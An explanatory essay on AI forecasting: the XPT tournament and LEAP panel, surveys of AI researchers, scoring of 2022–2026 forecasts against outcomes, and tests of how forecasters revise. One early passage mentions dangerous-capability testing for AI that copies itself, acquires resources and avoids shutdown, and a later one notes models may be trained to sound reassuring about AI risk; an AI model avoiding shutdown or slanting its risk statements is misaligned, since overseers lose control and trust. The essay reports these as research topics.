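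The participants' main job was to find cruxes, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their long-run forecasts. They and the organizers came up with about 250 candidates. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 (roughly 5%).

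That figure is an expected change, which weights each possible update by its probability. The skeptics thought there was only about a 1% chance of METR finding such abilities, so the question scored low for them, even though a positive finding would have raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes that people who disagree this much were unlikely to find one decisive question, because if they had one they would probably disagree less already. Still, the result means that events before 2030 will probably not settle the argument.

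The two sides were closer on some other questions than on their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

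### Whose estimate to trust

Superforecasters are commonly criticized for treating AI like the elections and wars on which they built their record, and Rosenberg and colleagues do describe the skeptics as "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group also reasoned from a base rate, noting that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals. The two groups disagree about which precedent fits AI, and a good record of forecasting Italian politics doesn't show which side is right. The skeptics also distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, and the marble experiment on chains of events gives that distrust some support.

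Superforecasters' expectation of slower progress seems to explain only part of why their estimates of risk are lower than experts'. After the XPT, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

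The experts have a selection problem, because people who think AI is harmless rarely make a career of studying its dangers. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Karger replies that selection could also work in the other direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

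AI Impacts' 2023 survey recruited researchers for their publications, not for any interest in extinction, and its medians were still 5% or 10%. Selection for concern is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although those researchers also answered in percent, which produced far higher estimates than odds did among the public. The XPT's experts and superforecasters both put the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there are data to work from, at about 0.004%, so the experts do not exaggerate every small probability.

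Another possibility is that both groups may simply have stuck to their first opinions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on long-run questions, because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. AI experts could fairly reply that they had already heard the arguments and had no reason to change their forecasts on hearing them again. This reply is less convincing for superforecasters who were new to the subject.

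None of this shows which group is right. Accuracy on the questions that have resolved so far doesn't help, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between that accuracy and views on long-run risk. Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups. He advises running a decision with both 0.3% and 3% to see whether it changes. Some decisions won't. For example, both groups in the XPT gave AI the largest share when dividing a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

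### Timelines in 2026

Superforecasters no longer have longer AI timelines than experts, so the familiar contrast between calm superforecasters and worried experts is out of date in at least that respect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT, AI experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. LEAP, the Institute's newer survey, covers AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's April and May 2026 wave, in which the median year for AGI was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with a median of 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

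The AGI dates need some care. LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The panelists were predicting when most of the panel would *agree* that such a system exists, on the assumption that this happens before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely. Without the assumption, the experts' even-odds date moves to roughly 2057. (An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional curve, which passes 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065.)

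Because the XPT and LEAP used different definitions and different experts, comparing their dates is a poor way to measure changes of mind. LEAP provides better evidence because it asked the same people twice about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters have therefore been catching up with the experts on AI's importance. This doesn't show that they have also moved closer on extinction, since even in 2022 the XPT's two groups disagreed much less about progress than about risk.

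### AI systems as forecasters

An organizer can also ask an AI system, since the best ones are nearly as accurate as top human forecasters on short-run questions. They are cheap enough to be asked the same question hundreds of times, in both timeline formats and with different anchoring numbers, which would show how much framing and anchoring change their answers. But matching superforecasters on questions that resolve within a few months is weak evidence of accuracy about AGI or extinction, because nobody knows how accurate superforecasters are on those questions either. AI models also learn from text that includes the human forecasts and the arguments behind them. If a model puts the risk of extinction at 3%, it may be repeating the experts' answer, so counting it as an independent forecast would be a mistake. Developers may also have trained the model to sound cautious or reassuring about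 AI, a problem that hardly arises with ordinary political questions.

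## Checking the forecasts against what happened

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. None of these was about extinction, but several asked how fast AI would improve, and there both groups had expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that each group had given in 2022 to what actually happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
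|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, so their squared errors are (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835. Somebody who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups did very badly. The two scores are closer than they should be, because squared error can't go above 1 and so barely separates 2% from 9% once the event has happened. The experts had thought the event almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had.

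The other questions don't show that AI experts are better forecasters in general. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be chance. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the outcome was 0.01 million. If specialists expect more progress from technology than generalists do, the experts may have been more accurate on AI partly because AI happened to advance quickly.

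Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two very simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend. A trend line is therefore a useful starting point for anyone paying for expert forecasts, who can then ask the experts why they depart from it.

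### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP's panelists started forecasting three years later, when chatbots were already in wide use, and most still underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked the panel's forecasts, including his own as a member, against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems.

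| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (median expert), 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
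| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. By May 8, while panelists were still responding, METR had measured one at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

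The experts' forecasts look even worse on programming, although a reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 was 33%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A score of 33% is five problems, about three more than the 14% forecast implied, and a single lucky solution raises the score by almost seven points. The 53% that Todd reports, presumably eight problems, is harder to attribute to luck.

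Todd traces his misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points as equal steps, but when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasting between the two trends seems a reasonable response to uncertainty, even though it turned out wrong, but he could have avoided the mistake about scale.

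### The Millennium problem

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of that kind around 2054, but AI did so in less than two years.

According to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026), OpenAI put roughly 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, after about 88 hours, the agents proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can develop infinite speed in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours checking the proof with the proof checker Lean. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits it to Levent Alpöge, an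 Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, so it is less clear evidence of what AI can do by itself.

Half of all events should happen before their median forecast date, so arriving before 2054 doesn't in itself count against the researchers. How bad the forecast was depends on the probability they gave to a date as early as 2026, which a median doesn't reveal. For a rough illustration, suppose a researcher thought the chance of a solution was the same every year until one appeared. A median of 2054 would then imply about a 4% chance by September 2026, which would make the forecast a bad miss but not an absurd one.

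The deadline in the question also strongly affects the score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, which gives a squared error of 0.16. Todd gave 7% for a solution by December 2027, and his squared error is 0.86. One person could consistently have made both forecasts, so someone who expected a solution much later than it came could still score well on the question with the distant deadline.

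### Forecasts that were close or too fast

A group that leaned toward short timelines did much better at forecasting 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The organizers had found most of them through X and an AI newsletter, and half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Some also gave ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the answer.

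| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
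| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The last column is about the nearest thing AI forecasting has to a direct test of calibration. Pooling all 906 ranges, about 77% contained the outcome, against the 80% they should have. But 906 ranges about seven outcomes are not 906 tests, and fewer than half of the respondents gave a range at all. (Epoch also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, and the hit rate may still refer to the old figure.)

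The revenue forecasts were the least accurate, and anchoring may have contributed. The survey form gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch later estimated that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the first figure and $19.2 billion from the second. The outdated figure accounts for perhaps a third of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue multiplied by about 4.8 in a year, while many respondents were extrapolating a doubling or tripling.

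The same people gave median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average squared error of the medians was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February that progress was running at about 65% of its pace. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario placed ten months after publication would take a little over fifteen months. Revenue was the exception, since the scenario had the largest AI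 company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

These percentages depend a good deal on the grading method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the February figure from 65% to 75%. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a central run of the authors' model, but 0.66 times when compared with the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The scenario also described the course of events its authors thought *most likely*, which was earlier than their median forecast, so they should have expected actual progress to fall somewhat behind the scenario.

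Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, because what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a tracker with no named author, is much harsher. It counts one hit among five settled predictions. The misses include predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code and by Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Both accounts can be right, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd's method treats it as a near miss. The Ledger also picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful.

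Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judged in October 2026 that they had been right. Moving every AI forecast earlier in response to the benchmark results would have made these forecasts less accurate. Expectations for the economy are still modest. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Tetlock and others (2026), economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public each gave a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth by 2030, compared with about 2% in official and private medium-run forecasts.

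### What a short record can show

The four AI results from the XPT favor the experts over the superforecasters, but they aren't independent evidence. Language models improved faster than either group expected, and all four results reflect this. Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, meaning that the outcomes were 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. If the faster improvement counts as a single surprise, the evidence is closer to three to one.

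Because of the same problem, these misses can't be used to measure calibration. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors are also likely to coincide. The record does support the narrower conclusion that forecasts have tended to predict gains in AI abilities and revenue later than they happened.

Even the lean is easy to exaggerate, because milestones that arrive early are the first to resolve. Imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster who in 2024 considered 20 milestones and gave each a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2045. Two should have arrived by now, each of them nearly two decades before its median date. An article about the resolved milestones would report that this forecaster had been decades too slow every time. The other 18 wouldn't appear in it. (Armstrong and Sotala's failed predictions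 had the opposite bias.)

Questions about a fixed date avoid this problem. Every question in Epoch's table resolved at the end of 2025, whatever happened. Four of its five median benchmark forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly, which is a much weaker tendency to underestimate than the mathematics forecasts suggest. Todd's comparisons for 2026 only partly avoid the problem. Because a record score can only rise, a forecast that was too low may already have been proved wrong by September, while one that was too high can't be proved wrong until December 31.

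The fixed-probabilities format may now seem better than the fixed-years format, because researchers given it expected HLMI about twice as soon and most surprises since then have been early ones. That is only an inference, since none of these reviews scores the two formats separately, and a format that simply biased forecasts toward earlier dates would also do well in a period of fast progress. The format also could not have corrected the forecast about Millennium problems. If it had mattered as much there as it did for HLMI, the overall median of 2054 would correspond to roughly 2045 in the fixed-probabilities group.

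A real test is possible because ESPAI assigned the question formats at random, and Adamczewski has already separated the 2023 answers by format. For the fixed-probabilities group, someone could collect the dates by which respondents gave a milestone a 10% chance of arriving, and count how often it had arrived by the dates that have passed. If the forecasts are well calibrated, that should be about one time in ten. For the fixed-years group, someone could count how many milestones arrived within the 2016 survey's ten-year horizon, which ended this year. Both counts would include the milestones that didn't arrive.

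Almost nothing in the record can be used to check forecasts of extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say the subject has slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', but a no would barely favor the superforecasters, who gave it 99% against the experts' 91%.

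### The revision test

One check on a forecaster doesn't require waiting for the outcome. If a forecaster says 30% today but expects to be saying 40% on average next year, they already have a reason to say 40%. For an unbiased forecaster,

$$p_{\text{today}}=E[\,p_{\text{later}}\,]$$

where $E$ means the average over everything the forecaster might learn in between. Such a forecaster will change their mind, possibly a lot, but shouldn't be able to predict which way the average change will go. A run of moves in one direction suggests someone who reacts too little to each piece of news. Constant reversals suggest someone who reacts too much.

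The rule holds exactly for probabilities and averages, but only loosely for median dates. A forecaster who gives HLMI the same chance of arriving each year will always put the median the same number of years away, so the median date moves back a year for each year that passes without HLMI. Medians that move earlier before HLMI arrives are therefore moving against the usual drift toward later dates.

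ESPAI's even-odds date for HLMI moved earlier twice, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, according to *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round. Sarma and colleagues note that FAOL moved from 2164 to 2116 between the last two of these surveys, and AI Impacts put "sooner than we thought" in the title of its report on the 2024 round. This looks like a community reacting too slowly, but the first HLMI move was only one year, the surveys questioned largely different people, and three moves in a row would go the same way one time in four even if each were equally likely to go either way. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift toward earlier dates across surveys, markets and models as a robust signal. A reader who expects the shift to continue should go further and adopt an even earlier date now.

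LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040 is a better test because the same people answered twice and each answer is an average, and the rule holds exactly for averages. Both groups' averages rose over the nine months, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants moved in both directions. On the ten-level scale, 15% rose by more than one level, 11% fell by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. One interval is not enough to tell whether the rise was predictable or just a response to surprising news.

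The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland cited faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. This change is more worrying than the response to METR's data, because people tend to overreact to such impressions.

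In November the forecasts moved earlier again. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI alone was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the authors now expect AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Three revisions, one to later dates and two to earlier ones, are too few to show bias, but an outcome that the model gave less than a 4% chance is a good reason to doubt the model. The authors are still working out where it went wrong.
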